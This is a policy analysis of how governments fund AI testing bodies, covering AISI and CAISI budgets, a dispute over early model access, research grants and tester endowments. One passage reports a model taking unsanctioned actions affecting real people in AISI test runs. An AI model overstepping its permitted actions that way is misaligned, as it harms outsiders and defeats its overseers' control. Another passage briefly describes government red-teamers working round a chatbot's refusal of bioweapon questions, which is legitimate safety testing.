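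The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the budget process. NIST sends a request to the department, which adjusts it to fit its own priorities and the administration's. The White House budget office then does the same. The president sends the result to Congress, where the House and the Senate each write a version and reconcile the two. After the president signs the law, the executive branch still reviews the agency's spending plan.

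Someone who disliked a finding could therefore cut CAISI's budget at four points (the department, the White House, Congress and the spending plan) without mentioning the finding. The process is also slow. In June 2026 NIST was already starting on its budget request for the year that begins in October 2027, so an institute that needs more computing power because models have improved may wait a long time to get it.

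The British process is shorter and less visible. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the website that published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Treasury agrees a spending limit with each department, parliament votes on the department's total, and ministers and officials divide it up. Members of parliament do not vote on AISI's share, whereas Congress named a sum for CAISI. The American method gives more people a chance to cut the budget but also makes a cut easier to notice.

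A government can put pressure on a testing institute without changing its budget. The US president nominates NIST's director, with the Senate's consent, and the directors of Britain's AISI work inside a ministry. No statute protects AISI's mandate, so ministers can change it with a press release. They did so in February 2025, when *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, announced a new team there on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same release announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow. The US government also removed the word "safety" from its institute's name, in June 2025. Ministers can also block publication, because an institute that is legally part of a ministry has no separate right to publish over a minister's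 objection.

### What six governments spend

| Country | Where the institute sits | Money |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | DSIT | About £66 million a year in January 2026; a further £120 million announced in October |
| United States | NIST | $10 million for 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre, announced in 2022 |
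| India | A network of institutions under the IndiaAI Mission | ₹204.6 million (about $2.5 million) over five years for all "safe and trusted AI" work, in the 2024 plan |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Within the host agency's budget |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Within the host institute's budget |

AISI's budget in January was roughly eight times CAISI's. AISI's budget also covers work other than testing, such as grants to outside researchers and non-profits, which DSIT (2025) opened to applicants worldwide. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million, which would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 per cent if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

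Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, and 25 other organisations, including the evaluator FAR.AI, wrote to Congress to ask for more funding for CAISI. According to their letter, CAISI receives $10 million of the $1.85 billion appropriated to NIST, its host agency, or about half of one per cent. That $10 million is slightly more than METR spent in 2024.

The administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. CAISI would gain because its work fits the president's plans for AI, so a president with different plans could cut its budget.

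The smaller institutes suggest that a government can start cheaply. Singapore gave the role to a university centre that already worked on related problems, and Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside established technical agencies, which saved setting up new organisations. South Korea also wrote its institute into its AI law, which makes it harder to close quietly. India planned to spend about $500,000 a year, less than twice the minimum salary that METR advertised for a tester in 2026. This was only 0.2 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, most of which went to computing and to helping Indian companies, so the small sum reflected India's priorities more than a lack of money.

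### How AISI lost early access and got it back

AISI's work depends on seeing models before developers release them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand this access. Only legislation could give it that power, but for almost three years the leading developers' goodwill was enough to get it access.

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 9 September 2026) describes the first time Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

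The wider policy became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and also gave the reason that "they're American companies". Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These were the models at issue, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

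On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed the request (Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British government confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, after working with the developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

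Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the news about Mythos 5.1, it lasted about a month. AISI could still query models on sale to the public, but it lost the chance to find a dangerous fault in a model before its public release.

The British institute had far more money than CAISI, its American counterpart, but still lost access at another government's request. CAISI's $10 million cannot explain why the companies complied. The administration had been vetting releases since at least June, when OpenAI restricted a new model at its request and Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of another (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models (Constantin, *The White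 House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). A government has this kind of influence over developers based on its own territory, and most countries have no frontier developer.

A more favorable reading of the episode is that AISI's reputation and Britain's diplomacy helped British officials recover access within weeks and without a law. A less closely allied country might have waited longer. Because the arrangement is still voluntary, the White House could make the same request about the next model.

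A legal right to test models would help, within limits. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them and fine a company that refuses. The EU can enforce this because developers want to sell to its several hundred million inhabitants. If a small country made testing a condition of sale, a developer might launch there later or not at all. Such a law also would not settle what a company should do if the US government told it to refuse. The legal changes that British ministers suggested on 12 October mainly concerned protecting essential services and reporting serious incidents and near misses. They would give AISI better information after a failure, but no right to access a model beforehand.

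### Company credits for a British laboratory

AISI's budget comes from taxes, but the British government has also begun to rely on the developers that AISI tests. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the contributions:

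- £100 million from the government
- £100 million from OpenAI in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models
- up to £100 million from Anthropic in model credits, access and technical support.

The companies are therefore to supply up to two-thirds of the total, though Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that their share is in credits and access, not cash. The companies decide how much the credits are worth, and the lab can spend them only with the company that gave them. The lab keeps cash once it has arrived, but a company can stop honouring credits or withdraw a model. The lab would then have to rebuild any disease surveillance it had built around that model.

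The lab will be an independent non-profit and is not meant to evaluate frontier models, so the companies are not funding their own evaluator. No evidence has emerged that either company tied its offer to AISI's findings. The conflict of interest is with the ministers who answer for both bodies. If AISI reported that a model was dangerous and the lab depended on that model, ministers would have a reason to play the report down. That reason would be weaker if contracts fixed the credits for several years, whatever AISI published, or if the lab built its tools to work with more than one company's models.

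AISI has a more direct connection with developers through its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and the government announced two more in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Their money does not pay for AISI's testing, but AISI runs the project and could lose a backer if a harsh evaluation led to a quarrel.

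### Size and secrets against political direction

Governments have funded larger staffs than donors have rarely matched. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that AISI has over a hundred technical experts, which is at least twice METR's whole staff at the start of the year. AISI pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but still attracts these experts, including some from OpenAI and Google. The appeal of public service evidently makes up for part of the difference in pay, which is encouraging for countries that could never match Californian salaries, though it may not be enough where the gap is wider.

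Governments also hold knowledge that private evaluators lack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. To judge whether an answer would help a terrorist, an evaluator has to know what correct instructions look like, and governments have good reason to restrict that knowledge to people with security clearance. Private evaluators can employ cleared staff, but they depend on a state to grant the clearance. Some state involvement is therefore hard to avoid in testing for biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, whoever pays for it.

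Critics of state institutes worry most about political direction. The 2025 change in AISI's mandate toward security is a mild example, since elected ministers have a good claim to decide which risks a publicly funded institute should investigate, and security was a defensible choice. But a ministry that sets an institute's subjects can, like a company that sponsors a drug trial, avoid an awkward result by never asking for the test. An institute would be harder to steer if it could spend part of its budget on subjects it chose itself.

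The temptation to promote national industry is clearer in the American case. In their presentation, Gates and Szakal justify the larger CAISI budget partly by the "global adoption of American AI" and by American dominance over foreign competitors, and they list the analysis of Chinese models among CAISI's tasks. CAISI had already published an evaluation in September 2025 that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek worse than American ones on performance, cost and security. The finding may well be right, but a reader in a third country cannot take it as a neutral comparison when the tester's budget depends on American sales. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), but outsiders cannot do the same for unreleased American models.

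Britain has fewer frontier developers to protect, which makes AISI more credible as a neutral judge of American and Chinese companies. But the package that gave AISI £120 million also gave £60 million to a state fund that invests in British AI companies, so AISI might have to test a company in which its government holds shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers by setting requirements for government purchases and developing shared tools. Other countries could use the tools, and common requirements would make private testing easier to compare. But an institute responsible for the growth of private testing firms would be a poor judge of their work. The proposal avoids part of this problem by having Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms.

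State institutes are useful because they have access and clearance, but these require secrecy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but outsiders cannot judge from that total how serious the faults were or whether the developers fixed them. AISI does sometimes publish uncomfortable results. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, as recounted in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The report embarrassed AISI as well as Anthropic, because AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet.

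That is good evidence that AISI can publish bad news, although an incident that had already affected outsiders would have been hard to keep quiet. A stronger safeguard would be a duty to publish, for every model, whether the institute tested it, for how long and with what access. Such a list would not disclose dangerous knowledge, and it would have revealed the September dispute without a leak to the press.

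### What the institutes share

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies similar to AISI, often with British help. Many of them belong to an international network that governments agreed to create in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has its own state testing bodies but was not a founding member.

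Software is probably the most useful thing the institutes share. AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. A new institute can therefore spend its first budget on people and computing instead of writing the same program again. Shared software also makes results easier to compare, but a fault in Inspect could mislead many institutes at once.

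Members also run tests together. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, institutes tried the same kinds of harmful request in ten languages and found that models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. They also found that people had to check the automated grading. This work suits an institute with little money because it needs native speakers more than expensive specialists and uses models that are already public. It also covers risks that American evaluators have less reason to study.

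Cooperation on unreleased models has been narrower. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, with the developers' agreement. The network cannot require developers to give its members access, and both governments in the September dispute belonged to it. An institute with a budget like India's could already use Inspect to test any public model in Hindi or Tamil. To test an unreleased American model, it would need the developer's permission and might also have to wait for the US government's.

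## Public grants and contracts for universities and outside testers

A government can also pay outsiders to evaluate AI. In most rich countries, politicians already set the total budget for academic research, and a research council divides it among proposals after peer review by other experts in the field. An annoyed minister would find it harder to punish an evaluator funded this way, provided the law protects the council and the terms of the grant protect the evaluator.

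### Who chooses the projects

In Britain this division of labour is called the Haldane principle. David Willetts (2010), then science minister, told parliament that researchers should decide on individual proposals through peer review, and that ministers should not set priorities within a research council's budget. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* made a weaker version law. Ministers must have regard to the principle when they fund or direct the councils but are not bound to follow it, and the Act's definition covers only decisions on individual proposals.

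The councils belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), an arm's-length body, which means it spends public money but makes its own decisions. DSIT tells UKRI its budget in yearly allocation letters, according to DSIT's *UKRI framework document* (2025). The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that UKRI spent £6.0 billion on research and innovation grants in 2023–24 and assessed 28,866 applications for competitive funding, so many that a minister could hardly steer the decisions individually.

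Ministers can more easily put pressure on a single organisation. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, to concentrate on defence and security, and warned that its long-term funding could be reviewed. The institute's funding was £100 million over five years, provided through a research council. The Act's definition of the Haldane principle offered it little protection because Kyle had not interfered with any individual proposal. A large evaluator that depended on one council grant would be in the same position.

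The German Research Foundation (DFG) has stronger defences. It is a private association made up mostly of universities and research organisations, although the federal and state governments provide nearly all its money. Researchers elect the boards that assess proposals, and scientists have more votes than governments on the committee that makes the final decisions. At the European Research Council (ERC), an EU body, a council of scientists sets the strategy, and scientific quality is the only criterion for a grant. The ERC gives established researchers up to €2.5 million over five years. Applicants can be of any nationality if they have a host institution in the EU or an associated country, so a researcher in a small country can get money that its ministers do not control.

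The National Natural Science Foundation of China also uses peer review, but the state has more say over the subjects. The foundation has been under the Ministry of Science and Technology since 2018 and publishes yearly guides to the topics it wants to fund. Since 2024, applicants have had to label proposals as free exploration or goal-oriented research. Separate national programmes are based on the government's technology plans. This system can move money into AI safety quickly when leaders want it to, but it gives evaluators less room to study subjects those leaders would rather avoid.

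A government can quickly weaken a funding system that rests largely on custom, as the United States did in 2025. That year the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled more than 1,500 grants that no longer matched the administration's priorities, including research on misinformation. In August an executive order directed agencies to treat peer review as advisory, have political appointees review new awards, and write grants so that agencies could end them "for convenience", even if the recipient had done nothing wrong. The White House also proposed cutting NSF's 2026 budget by 57 per cent. Congress rejected most of that cut, but setting the total budget did not protect individual grants.

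### Project grants, core grants and contracts

| Way of paying | What the money buys | Freedom to publish | Ability to keep staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Research that the applicant proposed | Usually wide, since funders expect academics to publish | Weak, because jobs end with the project |
| Multi-year core grant | An organisation's running costs | Wide, but the whole organisation depends on renewal | Strong until renewal approaches |
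| Service contract | Work that the government specified | Whatever the contract allows | Good for the contracted work, for as long as it lasts |

A core grant suits an evaluator best because it pays for staff between tests and lets those staff choose what to look at next. It also concentrates the risk in one decision, so it matters when that decision is made and who controls it. Germany's Leibniz Association is a group of research institutes funded mainly by core grants from the federal and state governments. Outside experts evaluate each institute at least every seven years. The next grant is worth a great deal to the institute, but the funder has few chances to withhold it and must explain itself if it ignores the experts.

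Project grants spread the risk, since a team can hold several from different funders, but they are usually too small to sustain a specialist organisation. The mean competitive UKRI grant in 2022–23 was £0.5 million, and METR's 2024 spending equalled about 12 such grants. One would pay a tester on METR's minimum advertised salary for just over two years, with nothing left for computing.

### British grants and their small print

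The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant schemes for outside researchers. The government announced the first in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the total for the second, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the total for the third.

| Scheme | Total | Size of each grant | Notable term |
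|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants (2024) | £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | Recipients must try to disseminate results and release software as open source |
| Challenge Fund (2025) | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | AISI normally pays at the end, after approving a final report |
| Alignment Project (2025) | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Funders decide any limits on publication case by case |

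None of these schemes was designed to pay for regular testing of frontier models. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) explicitly distinguishes its subject, the resilience of society and infrastructure, from the safety of the models. Two UKRI bodies organised the peer review for those grants, but AISI made the final choice. The Haldane principle in the 2017 Act protects the independence of the research councils but doesn't cover a ministry's own institute, which can therefore use the councils' reviewers and still make the funding decisions itself.

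The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it normally pays Challenge Fund recipients only after they have done all the work and it has approved their report, though it may agree to part-payments along the way. This gives AISI considerable leverage, because the whole sum depends on its approval. A university can wait for the money, but a small non-profit may have to borrow.

DSIT's standard agreement for the Alignment Project is better for cash flow, because it pays monthly, but it still pays only for costs that the recipient has already met. Its other terms pull in different directions:

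- The recipient owns the results and can spend the grant on publishing and publicising them, though not on lobbying.
- Either side can end the grant on 30 working days' notice, which replaces the three months in the ministry's template.
- DSIT can change the funded work or the amount by giving reasonable written notice.
- The recipient has to declare matching money from anyone else, and DSIT can forbid it to accept that money.
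- If a director or employee "brings the Authority into disrepute", DSIT can stop the grant and demand repayment of all of it.

The last clause is presumably meant for fraud and scandal, but its wording could also cover an accurate report that embarrassed the ministry. Adding a sentence that excludes research findings would make evaluators safer. DSIT could usefully refuse matching money to keep developers from funding their own evaluators, but it could equally do so to stop a recipient from finding a second source of support.

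In practice, the government has welcomed developers' money into the scheme. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Partners in the coalition can issue their own agreements on different terms, so an organisation that refuses money from AI companies, as METR does, would have to ask which partner was paying before it signed.

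### Contracts for outside testers

Governments buy testing mainly through service contracts. The largest British example is DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a £5 million contract for research and evaluations that went to Rethink Priorities UK, part of an international research organisation. DSIT gave quality 70 per cent of the marks and price 20 per cent. It received 18 bids, 13 from small or medium-sized organisations, which is encouraging for governments that doubt whether enough outside testers exist, though some bidders may not have been able to do the work.

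The £64,000 review of AISI's risk-assessment methods went to SaferAI, according to DSIT (2025). An institute that chooses and pays its own reviewer has the same conflict of interest as a company that hires its own auditor. A research council or parliament's audit office could commission the review instead.

The European AI Office has gone furthest in contracting out. Its €9.08 million tender covers five kinds of risk, plus a sixth lot for software and cloud infrastructure to test AI agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on an online forum, lists values for individual lots:

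- €2 million for cyberattacks
- €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- €1.8 million for loss of control
- €1.2 million for harmful manipulation.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes a three-year contract for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which FAR.AI leads with two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. If all six organisations shared the money equally, each would get €100,000 a year, well under half of METR's minimum salary for one tester. The contract can fund part of an existing team but could hardly create a new one. Several contractors have other public clients. SecureBio had already won an award from CAISI for similar evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy hired for the work on wider social risks, had earlier helped the AI Office prepare its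 code of practice for developers.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice with the same name as the law, calls for new evaluation tools "that are private to the Commission". Private tests give more meaningful scores, because developers could train their models on published questions. But outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a test they have never seen, and a contractor cannot build a public reputation on it. The Commission could publish the method, a few sample questions and the results while keeping most of the questions private.

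### American programmes and public computers

The NSF's most relevant programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, offered $20 million from 2023 for research on making AI systems safe, with grants of up to $800,000. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, were partners, so part of its money came from the same donors as Epoch AI's. NSF also makes larger and longer grants. In 2023, NSF and NIST gave $20 million over five years to TRAILS, a group of universities led by the University of Maryland that studies trustworthy AI. Five years is long enough to train and keep a team, unless the government ends the grant early.

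Public computing schemes reduce the second-largest cost of evaluation. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, gives researchers free access to more than 5,000 advanced chips. A university can use such a machine to test models whose weights are public and to retrain them to see whether their safeguards survive, but it cannot run a closed model.

The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, partly fills that gap by passing on donations from companies. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on subjects including safety and evaluations. The full $1 million would cover two and a half investigations for the whole country if each used tokens at the rate that three people did in the Hugging Face inquiry. A government could instead buy the tokens at the developer's price.

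### Four ways to develop a test

Governments need a way to decide which work to outsource. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a University of Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), compares four approaches to developing tests, as distinct from running them.

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A state institute | Security, independence from developers, classified information | Expensive; does little to build up outside evaluators |
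| A state institute with contractors | Specialist skills, easier oversight, classified information | Expensive; takes effort to coordinate |
| Outside groups with grants | Experiments, repetition by several teams, more evaluators | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The developer | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest; less oversight |

A government can use eight criteria to choose who should develop a test. Four concern the risk: the expertise it demands, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the developers have an incentive to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, its cost, the technical skills it requires, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works. Once the government knows who is capable, it considers which of them would be fastest and which is independent enough for the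 risk.

Two examples about biological weapons show how the criteria work. Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign this testing to a state institute. To test whether a model helps novices by explaining unclassified material, researchers can compare people who use it with people who don't. This requires biologists but no classified information, and there are many uncertain paths to harm, so the memo recommends funding several outside groups and possibly requiring developers to produce tests that others can verify.

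Separating the writing of a test from the running of it helps countries without frontier developers, since a university there can write a test that works on any model and give it to someone with access. But Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the two jobs cannot always be separated, because drawing out a model's hidden abilities may take repeated attempts on that model.

The memo describes heavy public support as temporary, lasting perhaps two to four years, after which governments would mainly oversee a self-sustaining market. This is its least convincing part. If developers pay the evaluators, the pressures seen in pollution audits and vehicle tests return, as the memo partly concedes. Its proposal that public bodies negotiate contracts and access on evaluators' behalf would reduce those pressures but keep the government involved for much longer.

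### After the first paper

Research funders favor new ideas, but evaluators have to repeat old tests on new models. The Challenge Fund asks for "novel, cutting-edge research projects", and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists novelty among the qualities most likely to get a proposal shortlisted. A team could therefore win a grant to invent a test for cyberattacks and publish a paper, then have no money to run the test on the next model.

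Environmental monitoring ran into the same problem. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, but budget cuts left a gap in the record in early 1964. He later had to persuade funders who regarded further measurements as routine. The record became some of the most important evidence of human influence on the atmosphere because he kept repeating the same measurement. Research councils can support such work if they classify it as infrastructure. NSF has paid for the General Social Survey, which asks Americans many of the same questions every year or two, since the 1970s. A council could fund a standard set of AI tests in the same way, with a separate budget so that it would not compete with new ideas for money.

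Short grants also make it hard to hire. AISI recommended up to two years for Alignment Project work in general, but four to six months for work it funded itself, and it expected teams to start about two weeks after signing. Applicants objected that they could not hire anyone in that time. AISI replied that they could build recruitment into their schedules, but a good researcher is unlikely to leave a permanent job for a six-month post. By August 2026, AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

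Universities also seldom have access to unreleased models, and a research council cannot grant it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest special research connections to models, work on developers' premises, and access that a state institute negotiates for outsiders. A council could then choose and pay the evaluators while the institute arranged their access and security clearance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri oppose making AISI a research funder because its technical staff are already its scarcest asset, and this division of work would also meet their objection. But an institute can only pass on access it has, so a university relying on AISI for early access would have lost it too during the September dispute.

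## Endowments and earmarked public money

Research councils protect evaluators from ministers' preferences about individual projects, but somebody still decides every few years whether to continue the funding. A state can avoid that decision by giving an evaluator an endowment, which it invests to pay its running costs. The state can also pass a law that gives the evaluator a fixed share of some revenue, such as a tax or court fines. Germany endowed its best-known product tester, although the endowment pays for much less of the work than one might expect.

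### Germany's product tester

The German federal parliament set up Stiftung Warentest in 1964 to give consumers impartial information. According to the foundation, its staff buy products anonymously in shops, commission independent laboratories to test them to its specifications, and grade the products from "very good" to "unsatisfactory". It sells the results through two magazines, a website and books, and it takes no advertising.

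The government paid the foundation a yearly grant to make up for the advertising income it gave up. This was a clear reason for a grant but did not determine its size, which varied from €0.5 million to €5.5 million a year between 2014 and 2023, according to Stiftung Warentest's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023). Meanwhile the government built up the foundation's capital, and it ended the grant after 2023, when the capital had reached the planned level. The basic capital is €180 million. At a return of 3 per cent, that yields €5.4 million a year, almost as much as the largest grant.

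| Source of income, 2023 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Magazines, website and books | €50.2 million | 78% |
| Returns on capital | €6.9 million | 10.7% |
| Licences to use the foundation's logo | €5.7 million | 8.9% |
| Federal grant | €0.5 million | 0.8% |
| Other | €1.1 million | 1.7% |
| **Total** | **€64.5 million** | |

Readers therefore pay for most of the testing, and the capital mainly covers shortfalls. In 2023 the foundation spent €3.1 million more than it earned before investment returns. The returns were more than twice that, but the foundation added €5.3 million to a reserve that preserves the value of its capital. This left about €1.5 million for the shortfall, and the foundation took the rest from other reserves. To pay all its costs from capital at 3 per cent, it would need about €2 billion.

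An AI evaluator could not expect to sell hundreds of thousands of magazine subscriptions, so an endowment would have to cover much more of its budget. Even at the German foundation, print subscriptions to the main magazine fell by 6 per cent in 2023, although income from the website rose by 15 per cent.

The endowment also leaves the government with other kinds of influence. It appoints all seven members of the supervisory board for four-year terms, and the board appoints the chief executive. Two members of the board that served until March 2024, including the chair, headed federal agencies. An advisory council of 18 people, six of them from industry, can veto planned tests. There is little sign that either body has made the foundation timid, and 74 per cent of Germans said in a 2023 poll that they had great or very great trust in its work. An AI evaluator would be more exposed under the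 same rules, because a few developers could fill the industry seats on a council that could stop tests of their own models. It would be safer to let industry comment on the programme without a veto.

### Selling the right to advertise a good grade

Stiftung Warentest earns nearly as much from the companies it tests as from its capital, because companies must buy a licence to print their grades on packaging or show them in advertisements. In 2023, licences cost from €11,300 for one year to €65,200 for three years, including cinema and television. The foundation still offered licences in autumn 2026, according to its *Werbung mit Tests* (2026).

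Generous grading would bring the foundation more money, because only companies with good grades want to advertise them. The same incentive pushed credit-rating agencies towards higher ratings, but it is much weaker here. Companies cannot choose whether the foundation tests them, and they pay only after it has published a grade. There were 545 licence contracts in 2023, and the most expensive brought in about 0.1 per cent of the foundation's yearly income. A separate non-profit company, RAL, negotiates the contracts, so the people who grade a product do not deal with its maker about money.

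These safeguards protect the grading of individual products better than they protect the grading scale. If the foundation lowered its standard for "good" across all products, it could sell more licences without favouring any company, and RAL's involvement would not prevent this. The foundation might also prefer to test the kinds of product whose makers advertise most. Household and garden goods accounted for 37 per cent of licences in 2023, and insurance for 20 per cent. There is no evidence that licence income influenced the choice of tests, and many consumers would want both categories covered anyway.

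The foundation started charging because companies were misusing its logo. Until 2013 they could use it without a contract, and some advertised outdated results or products that the foundation had never tested. Licence fees now pay for monitoring, and RAL objected to advertisements in 450 cases in 2023. The foundation also rebuys some licensed products to check that their quality has not changed. It retested 72 in 2023 and found no problems, after ending one licence in 2022.

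An AI evaluator would find it harder to keep the conflict of interest small. If five developers bought licences that made up 9 per cent of its income, each would account for almost 2 per cent on average. A developer can also change a model after a test more easily than a manufacturer can redesign a washing machine, so models with a safety badge would need frequent retesting. An evaluator with enough capital could let developers quote its findings for free and take legal action against those who misquoted them.

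### When a verdict is wrong

Capital does not protect a tester from being sued, and may make it a more attractive target. In its January 2021 issue, Stiftung Warentest's magazine graded a smoke detector made by Pyrexx "unsatisfactory", and Pyrexx went to court. A court-appointed expert and specialists the foundation consulted both concluded that the test conditions had put the detector at a disadvantage, and the foundation withdrew the grade in February 2024. By then the grade had driven Pyrexx into financial difficulty, according to the German newspaper taz.

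In April 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt ruled that the foundation was liable in principle for the consequences. The liability covers the foundation's own misconduct but not mistakes by the outside laboratories it hires, according to Euro Security's trade-press commentary *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026). The commentary welcomes this limit because liability for every contractor's error could have made the risk of testing impossible to calculate.

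German law had given testers wide latitude for half a century. In a 1975 case about ski bindings, the Federal Court of Justice held that a comparative test was lawful if the tester was neutral, competent and trying to be accurate, and if its methods and conclusions were defensible. No court had ever issued a final judgment ordering the foundation to pay damages, according to *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, a guide for companies that Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, wrote before the Frankfurt ruling.

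Careful testers still have a good chance of winning in court. In 2023 the company that sells Maxi-Cosi child car seats asked a Munich court to stop the foundation from giving two seats its lowest grade. The foundation had found naphthalene, a suspected carcinogen, in a warning label, and three samples were well over the limit it applied. The court refused without a hearing, and the company lost its appeal.

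The main danger for an AI evaluator is that it is more likely to be held liable for a wrongly harsh report than for a wrongly favorable one. A developer can show the sales it lost because of a harsh report, but people harmed by a model that the evaluator wrongly called safe would find it much harder to link their losses to the report. An evaluator worried about damages would therefore have a reason to soften findings it is unsure of, even if no developer paid it anything.

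Damages could also be much larger than in a case about smoke detectors. Besides its capital, Stiftung Warentest had about €11 million in general reserves at the end of 2023, which might not cover one quarter's lost sales at a leading AI company. The exemption for outside laboratories would also help less, because AI evaluators usually run their own tests. A single judgment could use up the capital meant to keep an evaluator independent, so a government that endows one could promise to pay damages for good-faith mistakes and leave the evaluator liable for recklessness.

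### Austria's renewals

Austria's product tester, the Verein für Konsumenteninformation (VKI), does similar work without a comparable endowment. Four organisations representing workers, employers, farmers and trade unions founded it in 1961. Only the Federal Chamber of Labour, which workers fund through compulsory contributions, is still a full member. The VKI runs most of its tests with foreign consumer organisations, and in 2023 it published the results of 29 Stiftung Warentest investigations in its magazine.

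The Austrian consumer ministry has changed the way it funds the VKI several times, as it describes in BMASGPK's *Bericht 2024 über die Finanzierung des Vereins für Konsumenteninformation (VKI)* (2025):

- until 2003, mainly membership fees
- from 2003 to 2020, a series of grant agreements and contracts
- from 2020 to 2022, special laws that provided €4.75 million or €5 million a year
- from 2023 to 2025, a three-year grant averaging €3.8 million a year, with a separate contract for lawsuits on consumers' behalf, worth €1.2 million in 2024.

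The ministry credits the longer agreements with making the VKI's income predictable and its finances stable. But on 19 November 2025, six weeks before the three-year grant was due to end, the responsible state secretary, Königsberger-Ludwig (2025), told parliament that the government was still in intensive talks about how to fund the following years. She guaranteed that the amount would stay the same, which she presented as a success given the state of the budget. This was a strong political commitment, but a fixed amount buys less each year as wages rise.

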